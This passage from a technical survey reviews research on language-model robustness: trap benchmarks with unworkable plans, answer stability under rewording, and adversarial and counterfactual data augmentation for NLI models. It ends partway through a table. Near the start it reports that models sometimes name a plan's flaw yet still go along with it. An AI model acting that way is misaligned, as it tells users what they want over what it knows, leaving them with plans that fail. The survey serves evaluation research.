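*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,145 questions with a similar trap. Each asks for help with a plan that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and includes numbers that suggest a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the flaw in the plan and declined to go along with it in 54.8% of cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%. The other ten models did worse.

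The models often failed despite having the relevant knowledge. Claude Opus 4.7 pointed out the problem but still went along with the plan in 13.5% of cases, and GLM-5.1 did so in 44.0%. When Wu and colleagues asked about the underlying fact in such cases without the original task, the models could usually supply it. These percentages don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers kept questions that a strong model had failed and rewrote those it had solved.

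Another weakness of a benchmark made only of traps is that a model could get a perfect score by objecting to every plan, good or bad, for the reason that applies to the trap. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by pairing each question with a version in which the hidden obstacle is gone. In one such version, the person only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, so they can walk.

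They first varied the distance for seven open models and recorded how strongly each preferred "walk" to "drive". The preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, whereas a model that accounted for the need to bring the car should have preferred driving at any distance. Mentioning the car wash shifted preferences towards driving by a roughly constant amount across distances, but for six of the seven models the shift was too small to change the answer at short range. GPT-OSS-120B correctly answered "drive", but it had only a weak preference for walking even to a coffee shop ten metres away, so its correct answer was poor evidence that it had reasoned about the car.

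To test closed models, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ by a few words. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes the object light enough to carry, which reverses the best choice. Contrast sets use the same kind of label-changing edit, and human raters confirmed that each edit changed the answer. The table shows how often a model chose the more cautious option, such as driving, with and without the obstacle.

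| Model | Obstacle present | Obstacle absent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed an obstacle, but it acted as though there was one in 18% of the trials without any. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as the human raters, whose score is somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only the pairs on which most raters agreed. The best models thus changed their answers when a few words changed the situation, which a model following only a surface cue could not have done.

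The pairs also help identify remedies that only make a model more cautious. One prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by nine points on a set of questions that all contained an obstacle, but it did not improve the difference between the model's two rates on the paired questions. Wu and colleagues report that simple prompts also greatly reduced failures on their benchmark. But every plan in that benchmark is impossible, so we can't tell from the scores whether the prompts led the models to check plans or just to object more often.

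## How stable are language models' answers when a question is reworded?

The tests above target cues that researchers already suspected. In 2026, several groups tested more broadly whether a model that answers a question correctly still does so when the question is reworded. Three of the four main studies produced their rewordings without checking which ones a model would get wrong, whereas a paraphrase attack searches for rewordings that cause wrong answers.

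### Twenty wordings of one problem

*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks: GSM8K (school maths word problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and MATH-Hard (harder maths). A language model reworded each problem, for example by making it more polite, setting it on a farm or splitting it into smaller questions. A second model discarded rewordings that changed the answer, leaving about 20 per problem. A third graded the tested models' answers.

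The table gives the GSM8K results. The "worst" score counts a problem as solved only if the model got the original and every rewording right, and the "best" score counts it if the model got at least one of them right.

| Model | Worst | As written | Best | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 38.0% | 94.8% | 99.0% | 60% |
| Phi-4 | 38.2% | 93.4% | 99.2% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.6% | 87.6% | 98.2% | 68% |
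| Granite-3.3-8B | 15.2% | 86.2% | 98.2% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.8% | 82.6% | 97.4% | 77% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.8% | 48.4% | 91.2% | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.4% | 48.0% | 88.8% | 91% |
| Granite-34B-Code | 1.4% | 48.0% | 88.6% | 97% |

Thakur and colleagues conclude that the best models' scores depend most on wording, because these models lose far more correct answers than they gain. This imbalance is largely due to their high starting scores, since a model that starts at 93% can lose up to 93 points but gain at most 7. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, shows that the stronger models lost a smaller share of the answers they had right.

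Nobody checked the rewordings by hand. When other language models wrote, checked and graded them, the average share of problems that models failed because of rewording fell from 45.9% to as little as 34.0%. The models' ranking from most to least fragile barely changed, so it is more trustworthy than the size of the effect.

### Why the worst score falls so far

If a model has a 5% chance of error on each of 20 rewordings of a problem, and the errors are independent, it will get all 20 right on only about 36% of problems (0.95²⁰), even though no wording is especially hard for it.

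Errors are correlated across wordings because some problems are harder than others. If the same 5% of problems fail under every wording, the worst score, which counts only problems answered correctly under all wordings, is 95%. If every problem fails under exactly one of its 20 wordings, the worst score is zero. Average accuracy is 95% in both cases, so the worst score is hard to interpret without the average.

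Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the GSM8K problems as written, but only 38.2% in every version. The drop shows that its answers depend on the wording, since otherwise the score would have stayed at 93.4%. It doesn't show that the rewordings were harder than the originals, because with the same independent 6.6% chance of error on every version, Phi-4 would get all 21 versions right for just 24% of problems. (In one place the paper puts the number of rewordings at roughly 13, which would give 38%.)

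The worst score also falls as the number of rewordings grows. Across all models and benchmarks, the full set of rewordings changed whether the answer was right on 67.2% of problems, while a single rewording chosen at random did so on only about 20%. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) similarly reports more distinct answers with each added paraphrase, up to five. Worst scores are therefore comparable only between tests with similar numbers of rewordings.

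Lucky guesses can inflate best scores. Someone guessing at random among four options would get at least one of 20 tries right 99.7% of the time, so a best score of 97% on MMLU is no evidence of hidden knowledge. Lucky guesses are much less likely on maths problems with open answers.

### Steady averages and changing answers

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two of maths problems, none of them multiple choice. Each GSM8K problem had about 8.4 paraphrases on average. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases and checked that they asked for the same thing as the original. The researchers kept a paraphrase only if a natural language inference (NLI) model also classified it and the original as entailing each other.

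| Model, on GSM8K | As written | Average over all wordings | Right on every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0% | 89.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.2% | 88.9% | 67.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 95.4% | 90.5% | 71.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.9% | 80.0% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 62.7% | 58.3% | 22.2% |

GPT-4.1's errors on different wordings of the same problem were far from independent. If they had been independent, then at 89.7% accuracy and about 9.4 wordings per problem, it would have answered every wording correctly for only 36% of problems, about half the actual figure. Most of its failures were also isolated. Among the problems it got right as originally written, 26% had at least one wording it got wrong, but only 1.9% had a majority of wordings it got wrong.

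A model's average accuracy can stay the same even when rewording changes which questions it gets right. Qwen3-1.7B answered 16.9% of TruthfulQA questions correctly as originally worded, and the same share when each question was scored by the majority verdict across its wordings. But about 6% of the questions changed from right to wrong between the two scorings, and about another 6% changed from wrong to right.

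Five people checked about 1,250 paraphrase pairs and agreed with the automatic filter on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the dataset. Agreement was lowest on GSM8K, at 92.4%. If the other 7.6% of GSM8K paraphrases were bad and spread randomly across the problems, about half of the problems would have at least one. That could explain much of the gap between the average score and the score for answering every wording correctly.

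A stricter filter that also required GPT-5's approval raised agreement to about 97.7%. Faghih and colleagues say that their conclusions held, and the overall pattern did, but the effect on strong models shrank. The share of GSM8K problems on which the majority verdict differed from the original one fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but only from 13.7% to 13.1% for Llama 3 8B. Bad paraphrases seem to account for a substantial part of the instability in the strongest models but little of it in the weaker ones.

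The study also casts doubt on the earlier table's row for Qwen3-8B. The model scored 93.2% on the original GSM8K questions in this study, but 48.0% in Thakur and colleagues' test. A gap that large probably comes from how they ran or graded the model, and the same fault could make its answers look unstable.

### New words or new structure?

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) separated vocabulary changes from syntax changes. GPT-4o wrote one paraphrase of each kind for every question in six multiple-choice benchmarks. Three experts rated a sample of the paraphrases, and about 98% of their ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. In the table, a negative drop is an improvement.

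| Model | Accuracy as written | Drop, new words | Drop, new syntax | Drop, typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 4.8 | 5.7 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7% | 0.6 | 1.2 | 9.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | −1.9 | −2.4 | 7.1 |
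| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | −2.7 | −1.8 | 9.3 |

Changing a question's syntax hurt scores slightly more than changing its words for seven of the eight models, but the difference was always under one point. Typos hurt scores much more than either. Only GPT-5 lost several points when questions were paraphrased, and how much it lost depended heavily on the benchmark. Romanou and colleagues warn that paraphrasing by a language model may make questions easier by standardising the language, which could explain why the two Llama 3.1 models improved.

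To measure the changes that these averages hide, Romanou and colleagues split the variation in a model's results into two parts. If *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *m* is the share of a question's versions that the model gets right, then

Var(*Y*) = Var(*m*) + mean of *m*(1 − *m*)

The first part is large when a model finds some questions consistently easier than others, and the second when it gets one version of a question right and another wrong. For example, a model that gets half the versions of every question right has nothing in the first part. The second part made up roughly half of the total for most of the open models and over a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. However, the versions included typos and stray punctuation as well as paraphrases, so these shares don't measure sensitivity to rewording alone.

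Step-by-step reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.5 only a little, raising its accuracy on clean text from 92.0% to 93.0% and reducing the loss from damaged text from 2.79 points to 2.38. That test covered typos, missing function words and extra spaces, but no paraphrases. In Faghih and colleagues' study, reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's every-wording score by only about three points on GSM8K, but from 76.7% to 93.6% on the harder MATH-500 problems.

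### Rewording compared with repetition

A model can also give different answers to exactly the same question. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10% to 34% of the variation in outputs to repeated sampling from one model. If a study collects only one answer per wording, this variation can look like an effect of the wording.

None of the three studies discussed so far measured how much a model's answers vary when the same prompt is repeated. Thakur and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero, and Faghih and colleagues also used deterministic settings. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once and therefore call their estimate of sensitivity to wording an upper bound. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) notes that repeated requests can produce different outputs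 even at temperature zero.

Repeating the identical question would not isolate the effect of wording either. A model that gives the right answer only slightly more probability than a wrong one will output it every time at temperature zero, yet almost any change to the input may change its answer. Thakur and colleagues' results include a rough control for this. Adding blank space, which changes no words, turned 11.7% of correct answers into wrong ones. Splitting a problem into smaller questions, the most harmful kind of rewording, did so for 48.9%. The difference between the two figures is a better guide to the effect of wording than the 48.9% alone.

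Two smaller studies did include repeated runs. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models ranked genes from a fixed table of data. Some gave nearly the same list each time a prompt was repeated, but very different lists for two similar prompts. Repeating only one prompt would have made these models look reliable. However, the two prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so some of the difference between the lists may have been justified. *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026) compared five wordings of an instruction with five runs of the original, and found that judgements about online discussions were broadly consistent across the wordings.

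The largest comparison is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 136 groups of four similar prompts. At least three of four people had solved the first prompt in each group. The researchers ran each prompt six times and used the results to calculate how often a model would get one prompt right four times in a row, and how often it would do so for all four prompts in a group, which takes 16 right answers.

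| Model | One try | Same prompt, four tries | All four prompts, four tries each | Expected if the prompts failed independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 90.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 83.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% | 81.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 77.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 70.1% |

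The top five models averaged 86% on the strictest measure. GPT-6.2 Astra nearly always failed the same prompts, so random errors can't be the main cause of its failures. If each try had an independent 2.2% chance of failure, it would get a prompt right four times in a row 91.5% of the time, but it did so 97.5% of the time. A model's failure on one prompt did little to predict failure on the other three in its group, as shown by the last two columns, which are close for every model.

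Some feature of the individual prompt must therefore affect the answers, but it may not be the wording. The prompts in a group follow the same logic but can differ in names, layout, pictures and the correct answer. Images accompany 58% of the prompts, and misreading an image caused about 73% of the wrong answers. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, which may have been harder than the others. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had failed, so the scores don't measure how often models fail on ordinary questions.

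### What instability says about lexical cues

A changed answer after a rewording has at least five possible explanations, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Ordinary error | Repeated runs or trivial edits of the original cause as many failures as the rewordings |
| Faulty paraphrase | People who see only the new wording give a different answer from the official one |
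| Lost information | People can't answer the new wording, and models recover when the missing fact returns |
| Unfamiliar wording | Failures increase as the wording gets rarer, with no particular wrong answer favoured |
| Learned cue | Adding or removing a word shifts answers in a predictable direction, even when the replacement is just as common |

In one of Thakur and colleagues' examples, the rewording may have dropped information needed for the answer. The original problem gives the thicknesses of some books and asks for the total. The rewording begins "How much less thick is the third book than the second book?", and the parts printed in the paper contain no measurements. Phi-4 replied that it had insufficient information, which counted as a failure but may have been correct.

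The models largely agreed on which kinds of rewording were most harmful, with an average rank correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models. This agreement could come from a shared weakness or from broken questions, which every model will fail. Having people answer a sample of the most harmful rewordings would distinguish these explanations.

When Faghih and colleagues reworded GSM8K problems, the average scores of all 13 models fell, but only by three to six points. Unfamiliar wording might explain the drop, because the original text is more likely to have appeared in training data. But bad paraphrases could also account for a drop of that size. They also point out that models often failed the original problem and then solved a paraphrase, which memorisation of test questions can't explain by itself.

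The evidence for learned cues is the weakest, partly because these benchmarks are poorly suited to finding them. In NLI, a word such as "never" can point to one of three fixed labels. Maths problems have no fixed labels, though a word can still suggest an operation. Suppose a problem reads "Anna has five apples, two fewer than Ben. How many does Ben have?" A model that subtracts whenever "fewer" appears will answer three instead of seven, but it will answer correctly if the problem says that Ben has two more than Anna. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, this will look like instability, so finding the cue requires examining the wrong answer itself.

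None of the three rewording studies reports whether wrong answers lean in the direction a cue would predict. Faghih and colleagues distinguish between different wrong numbers only to measure how widely the answers spread. Romanou and colleagues' small losses from new vocabulary suggest that, except for GPT-5, the models' average scores on those benchmarks depend little on particular words. Kelly and colleagues come closest to identifying a cue. According to a language model's classification, in about 8% of wrong answers the tested model missed a changed detail in the question and either solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise.

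## Does training on altered examples protect against other shortcuts?

A model that fails on altered sentences can be trained on more of them, with the correct labels. This often fixes the targeted failures, as it did for BERT on HANS and PAWS. It is less clear whether the model also improves on kinds of alteration that were not in its training data.

In its strict form, adversarial training looks for the model weights *θ* that minimise

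average over (*x*, *y*) of max *L*(*f_θ*(*x′*), *y*), for *x′* in *B*(*x*)

Here *y* is the correct label of the text *x*, *B*(*x*) is the set of permitted edits of *x*, and *L* is the loss, a penalty for wrong or low-confidence answers. The model trains on the permitted edit of each text that gives the highest loss. That edit depends on the model's current weights, so the search has to be repeated as the weights change.

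Another method, which takes less computation, is to produce a fixed set of altered examples once, add them to the training data and train as usual. A model can fit all of these examples and still fail on other permitted edits. Neither method gives any assurance about edits outside *B*(*x*).

### A guarantee for a list of synonyms

Checking every permitted edit is rarely possible, and an attack may miss the worst one. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) instead calculate a limit on the loss that no version can exceed, using interval bound propagation:

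1. At each position in the sentence, take the vectors of the original word and its permitted replacements. Record the lowest and highest value of each coordinate.
2. Carry these intervals through the network. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix *W* and adds *b*, an interval with centre *c* and half-width *r* becomes one with centre *Wc* + *b* and half-width |*W*|*r*, where |*W*| is *W* without its minus signs.
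3. At the end, compare the lowest possible score of the correct label with the highest possible scores of the others. If the correct label still wins, no combination of replacements can change the answer.

A toy sentiment model might add up one number per word and call a review positive if the total is above zero. Suppose "moving" counts 1.2 and its permitted replacements "touching" and "poignant" count 0.9 and 0.7, while "film" counts 0.3 and "movie" −0.4. The total for "moving film" then lies between 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 and 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5, so all six versions are guaranteed to be positive. If "movie" counted −0.8, the lower end would be −0.1 and the guarantee would fail. Training would then push the numbers for "film" and "movie" closer together, which can remove a lexical cue. In a deep network, the intervals also include values that no actual sentence produces, so the guarantee can fail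 even when the model is robust.

Each word could be replaced with one of up to eight near neighbours, drawn from the same kind of list as in the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues. Under that attack, models trained with interval bounds kept an accuracy of 75% on IMDB reviews, compared with 35% for models trained on added examples and 8% for ordinary models. The models trained with interval bounds also reached 75% on SNLI. This training lowered accuracy on unaltered text by several points.

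The guarantee depends on the quality of the substitution list. Chiang and Lee found few true synonyms among a word's nearest neighbours in this kind of vector space, so the training also teaches a model to ignore some replacements that change the meaning. The guarantee does not cover reordering either. A model that treats "doctor" and "physician" alike can no longer rely on exact word matches, but it may still classify "The lawyer thanked the doctor" as following from "The doctor thanked the lawyer".

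### Moving the distractor

Jia and Liang found early evidence that training on a fixed set of altered examples may not protect a model when the alteration changes slightly. Their attack adds a sentence at the end of a passage, worded to resemble the question without answering it. When they retrained a reading-comprehension model on such passages, its score rose from 34.8 to 70.4, measured by word overlap between its answers and the correct ones. They then moved the added sentence to the beginning and drew its false answers from a different list. The retrained model scored 39.2, only slightly above the 34.3 it scored without the extra training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to avoid certain names from the original list.

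Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed using this kind of retraining to diagnose why a model fails a challenge set. They train the model briefly on part of the set and test it on the rest. If the score recovers, the original data had a gap. If it doesn't, the model itself has a weakness. If the score on the original test falls sharply, that suggests the model has overfitted to the new examples.

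When a model regains accuracy after training on altered examples, the result is ambiguous because the test examples come from the same source as the new training examples. In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) therefore varied one property at a time between the training and test examples. They started with a BERT model trained on MNLI and chose two kinds of inference.

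The first was the dative alternation, as in "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". Valid hypotheses rearranged a sentence such as "The allies have promised to lend Italy some of their land", while invalid ones cut the sentence short, leaving "The allies have promised to lend Italy". BERT labeled nearly all of both kinds as entailed, so it got 99.9% of the entailments right but only 2.3% of the contradictions. Training on up to 4,000 extra examples raised accuracy on the contradictions to about 90% and lowered accuracy on MNLI by about two points.

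This was a gap in the data, according to the inoculation test. The new knowledge carried over well to verbs missing from the extra examples, but less well to new grammar. A model trained on short, simple sentences did worse on long, complex ones than a model trained on complex sentences.

The second inference was about numbers. If a union has more than 4 thousand members, it has more than 3 thousand, but may or may not have more than 5 thousand. After 10,000 or more extra examples, BERT seemed to have learned this too. Rozen and colleagues then trained it only on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on numbers from 60 to 79 or from 200 to 299. Even after 20,000 examples, accuracy stayed below 70%, much lower than on numbers in the training range. They conclude that BERT had memorised pairs of numbers and has an inherent weakness in arithmetic.

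BERT could plausibly have memorised the number pairs, since 20 numbers form only 400 ordered pairs. It is less certain that the weakness is inherent. When the training numbers ranged from 2 to 999, BERT became almost perfect on sentences built from unseen templates after training on 100,000 examples. That range allows nearly a million ordered pairs, so BERT can't have memorised them all. The narrow range of the training numbers may have caused much of the failure.

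### A few hundred swapped sentences

McCoy and colleagues removed BERT's failures on HANS by training it on 30,000 examples built like those in the test. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) used far fewer examples and different sentences. They tested whether BERT lacks the grammatical information needed for HANS, or has it but doesn't use it because MNLI rarely requires it. If BERT already has this information, a few examples of one construction should also help with others.

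The best method took a hypothesis from MNLI, such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", and used it as a new premise. It then swapped the subject and object to make a new hypothesis, "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", and labeled the pair "not entailed". Some of these labels were wrong. If a buyer met a seller, for example, the seller probably met the buyer too. Even so, accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%.

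The next table shows the effect of adding 405 such pairs, about 0.1% of the training data. The last two columns average the scores on entailed and non-entailed pairs, so guessing gives 50%.

| HANS pairs | Not entailed, before | After | Entailed, before | After | Average, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 28% | 71% | 96% | 77% | 62.0% | 74.0% |
| – passive premises | 1% | 29% | 100% | 67% | 50.5% | 48.0% |
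| Subsequence | 5% | 25% | 99% | 84% | 52.0% | 54.5% |
| Constituent | 13% | 23% | 99% | 97% | 56.0% | 60.0% |

The gain on the overlap pairs extended to constructions that the added examples were not designed to teach. Accuracy on non-entailed pairs with a relative clause, such as "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" and "The banker called the tourists", rose from 33% to 77%. Training on randomly shuffled sentences with random labels did not help, so disordered text alone was not enough. Min and colleagues conclude that, for these constructions, BERT already had the grammatical knowledge and needed only a little extra training to use it.

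On average, little of the improvement carried over to the other two rules. On the subsequence pairs, BERT's accuracy rose 20 points when the rule was wrong but fell 15 points when it was right. The model had mostly become less likely to answer "entailment". An exception was pairs such as "The managers heard the secretary resigned" and "The managers heard the secretary", where accuracy rose from 2% to 47%.

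BERT did worse on passive sentences with more training. After 1,215 added pairs, it accepted 67% of the valid hypotheses about passive sentences and 87% of the invalid ones, for an average accuracy of 40%. For "The authors were supported by the tourists", the valid hypothesis is "The tourists supported the authors", which reverses the order of the two nouns, while the invalid hypothesis keeps it. BERT may have learned to reject hypotheses that reverse the nouns, a new shortcut that the swapped sentences would encourage. That can't be all it learned, because the banker comes before the tourists in both of the sentences about the actors, and BERT got much better at rejecting such pairs.

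### Unlearning a cue without learning the task

Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, tested the suspicion that counterexamples teach a model to drop a cue without teaching it what to use instead. They trained small networks on the kind of number sequences described earlier, in which the cue is a 2 and a target feature determines the label. In the initial 200,000 training examples, the cue and the target feature always occurred together or not at all. The researchers then added two kinds of counterexample in different amounts:

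- **The cue without the target feature.** The NLI equivalent is a pair such as "The doctor thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the doctor", where the words match but nothing follows. A template can produce thousands of these.
- **The target feature without the cue.** The NLI equivalent is an entailment with few shared words, such as "The physician thanked the attorney". Examples like this usually need a human writer.

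Across 1,191 trained networks, adding counterexamples that contained only the cue clearly improved accuracy on test items of the same kind. On average, it had no detectable effect on items that contained only the target feature. As in Lovering and colleagues' experiments, networks needed very few counterexamples when the target feature was easy to extract. When it was hardest to extract (two equal numbers side by side), the networks stopped relying on the cue, the number 2, but often did not use the target feature either. This happened even when the cue-only counterexamples were as common as the ordinary positive examples.

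Small additions could also do harm. Adding up to about 2,000 examples with only the target feature raised accuracy on such examples but tended to lower it on sequences with neither feature. The networks seemed to be moving from "no 2 means no" to "no 2 means yes", which relies on the same cue. They began to use the target feature only after larger additions. A test limited to the added kind of example would have missed the fall in accuracy.

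Jha and colleagues report only partial support for their hypothesis. For two of the harder target features, counterexamples containing only the cue helped somewhat with the other kind of item, though several times less than with their own kind. The networks also had no pretraining, whereas BERT starts with usable representations of grammar. This may be why a few hundred swapped sentences helped BERT more than thousands of counterexamples helped some of these networks.

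### Examples that people edit

Researchers can ask people to change whatever determines the label instead of targeting one cue. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) asked crowdworkers to make minimal edits to either the premise or the hypothesis of an SNLI pair so that a different label became correct. This expanded about 1,700 original pairs into a training set of 8,300.

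As with contrast sets, a cue that survives the edit can't correctly predict both labels, and the edited data contains weaker hypothesis-only cues than SNLI. But this doesn't show whether a model trained on the edited data does better on other data.

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, compared RoBERTa models trained on the 8,300 original and edited pairs, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the 1,700 originals alone. On MNLI, training on the original and edited pairs gave better results than training on the originals alone, but no better than training on the same number of ordinary pairs. Results on most of their diagnostic tests were similar.

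On one test, models trained on the edited data did worse than models trained on either alternative. The test adds "and false is not true" to every MNLI hypothesis, which introduces a negation word without changing the answer. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edited pairs had strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. People often add "not" when they need to contradict a sentence with a small edit, as the original SNLI writers did.

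The edited data is also less varied. It contains 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary pairs. If writing a new pair takes about as long as editing an old one, as Huang and colleagues assume, there is little reason to collect edits as training data. Their experiment is less informative about HANS, because all their models scored below 3% on examples of that kind, which is too low for a useful comparison.

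Joshi and He (2022), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation that partly supports both sides. People edit features that do determine the label, so the model learns something useful about them. But other relevant features, left unedited, stay the same when the label changes, so the model can learn to ignore them. For example, if most contradictions come from added negations, a model may learn less about opposites or numbers. Joshi and He also found that the edits can strengthen existing spurious correlations. They recommend more varied edits, which fits Rozen and colleagues' results for syntax and number ranges.

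Language models now make it easier to produce varied training examples. *VAULT* (2025) finds examples similar to a given premise and prompts a language model to write hypotheses that a RoBERTa model misclassifies. Several language models check the labels, and RoBERTa then trains on a growing share of the new examples. Its accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.6% on SNLI, from 75.0% to 81.0% on ANLI and from 54.7% to 72.0% on MNLI.

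These gains don't show that RoBERTa stopped using shortcuts. The test sets still contain the usual cues, so a model could improve by using them better. The largest gain also started from a very low score. RoBERTa models trained on MNLI itself reach about 88%, so much of the improvement may come from practice with a wider range of text. Scores on HANS or on edited premises would be more informative.

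### Why removing one shortcut can expose another

Even if every added example is valid and the model stops using the targeted cue, its answers can get worse on some sentences. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Ali Alavi works out when this happens in a simplified linear model. The model has a core feature, which is the one it ought to use, and several independent shortcuts. Training on edits that randomise a shortcut reduces its weight to zero. The answer to any text then depends on a margin:

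margin = strength of the core + strengths of the remaining shortcuts that point to the right answer − strengths of the remaining shortcuts that point to the wrong one

The answer is right if the margin is above zero. In one version of the theory, a feature's strength is the logarithm of the odds that it points to the right label in the training data. A feature with a strength of 1 is then right about 73% of the time, and one with a strength of 1.5 about 82%.

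Suppose an NLI model gives weight 1 to a comparison of two sentences' meanings, weight 1.5 to word overlap as a sign of entailment, and weight 1 to negation words as a sign of non-entailment. The premise is "The doctor thanked the lawyer" and the hypothesis is "The doctor never thanked the lawyer". The meaning comparison and "never" both favor non-entailment, while overlap favors entailment, so the margin for the correct answer is 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5 and the model gets the pair right. If training removes only the negation shortcut, the margin falls to 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the model gets the pair wrong, because the negation shortcut no longer offsets the overlap shortcut. If training removes both shortcuts, the margin is 1 and the model is correct again.

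The same calculation for every combination gives this table:

| Shortcuts removed | Neither misleads | Overlap misleads | Negation misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Negation | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Overlap | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The lowest margin in a row always rises when training removes another shortcut. Removing negation, for example, raises it from −1.5 to −0.5. Accuracy on the worst group of texts therefore never falls, although accuracy on another group can. Training doesn't always need to remove every shortcut, because the model is right in all four columns once the core is stronger than the remaining shortcuts combined. Removing overlap leaves the core and negation exactly equal, which counts as an error, but a slightly stronger core would be enough.

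Most of the experiments use images. In one, photographs of birds had two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Removing the background shortcut raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy on photographs with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Removing both raised accuracy on the worst group to 98.2%. In another, a network distinguished cats from dogs in pictures with eight artificial shortcuts. Removing four reduced average accuracy from 89.7% to 47.3% on pictures where only the other four were misleading, so the protection did not extend to the remaining shortcuts.

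These effects are strongest when every training example is edited. In simulations where half the examples were unedited, only 35% of the predicted losses occurred, because the model kept some reliance on the edited shortcuts. Most of the text studies add edits to a much larger ordinary dataset, so both the benefit and the damage should be smaller there than in the table.

### How one invalid edit can undo the gain

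The theory also covers edits that change the correct answer while the old label stays attached. Suppose that in 1,000 training examples, the core and the shortcuts that training has left alone always agree with the label. One invalid edit breaks the core's perfect record, because the text now means something else. The remaining shortcuts still match the label in all 1,000 examples. A linear model trained for long enough to fit every example with the widest possible margin can then put all its weight on the shortcuts and none on the core. (The proof also requires a valid edit in which the randomised shortcuts point the opposite way from those in the invalid one.)

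In a simulation, the model got every group right without the invalid edit, but when the edit was included, accuracy on the worst group fell to zero after 873 training steps. Penalizing large weights helped, and with the strongest penalty tested, the model tolerated 30 invalid edits in 1,000.

Real data is rarely so clean. MNLI, for example, contains exceptions to the overlap rule, and even one genuine example in which a remaining shortcut misleads makes the model give the core feature some weight again. With noisy data, the linear model can tolerate some invalid edits, and the share it can tolerate grows as training removes more shortcuts. With five shortcuts of different strengths and a core feature that is right 95% of the time, the limit was 7.7% after training removed the two strongest shortcuts and 24.3% after it removed three.

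The pattern was similar for photographs of birds. When training removed only the background shortcut, making 5% of the edits invalid lowered accuracy on the worst group from 93.4% to 63.4%. The text attacks described earlier often produce invalid edits at much higher rates, so filtering out those edits matters even more for training than for testing.

### A test on HANS

The paper's main experiment on text used BERT and MNLI. A language model rewrote training pairs following 12 instructions, such as making the hypothesis longer, changing names or adding a negation. An NLI model then checked that the label was still correct. In one method, an algorithm repeatedly chose the kinds of rewriting that changed BERT's answers most, and BERT trained on a growing collection of them.

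| Training | Accuracy on HANS |
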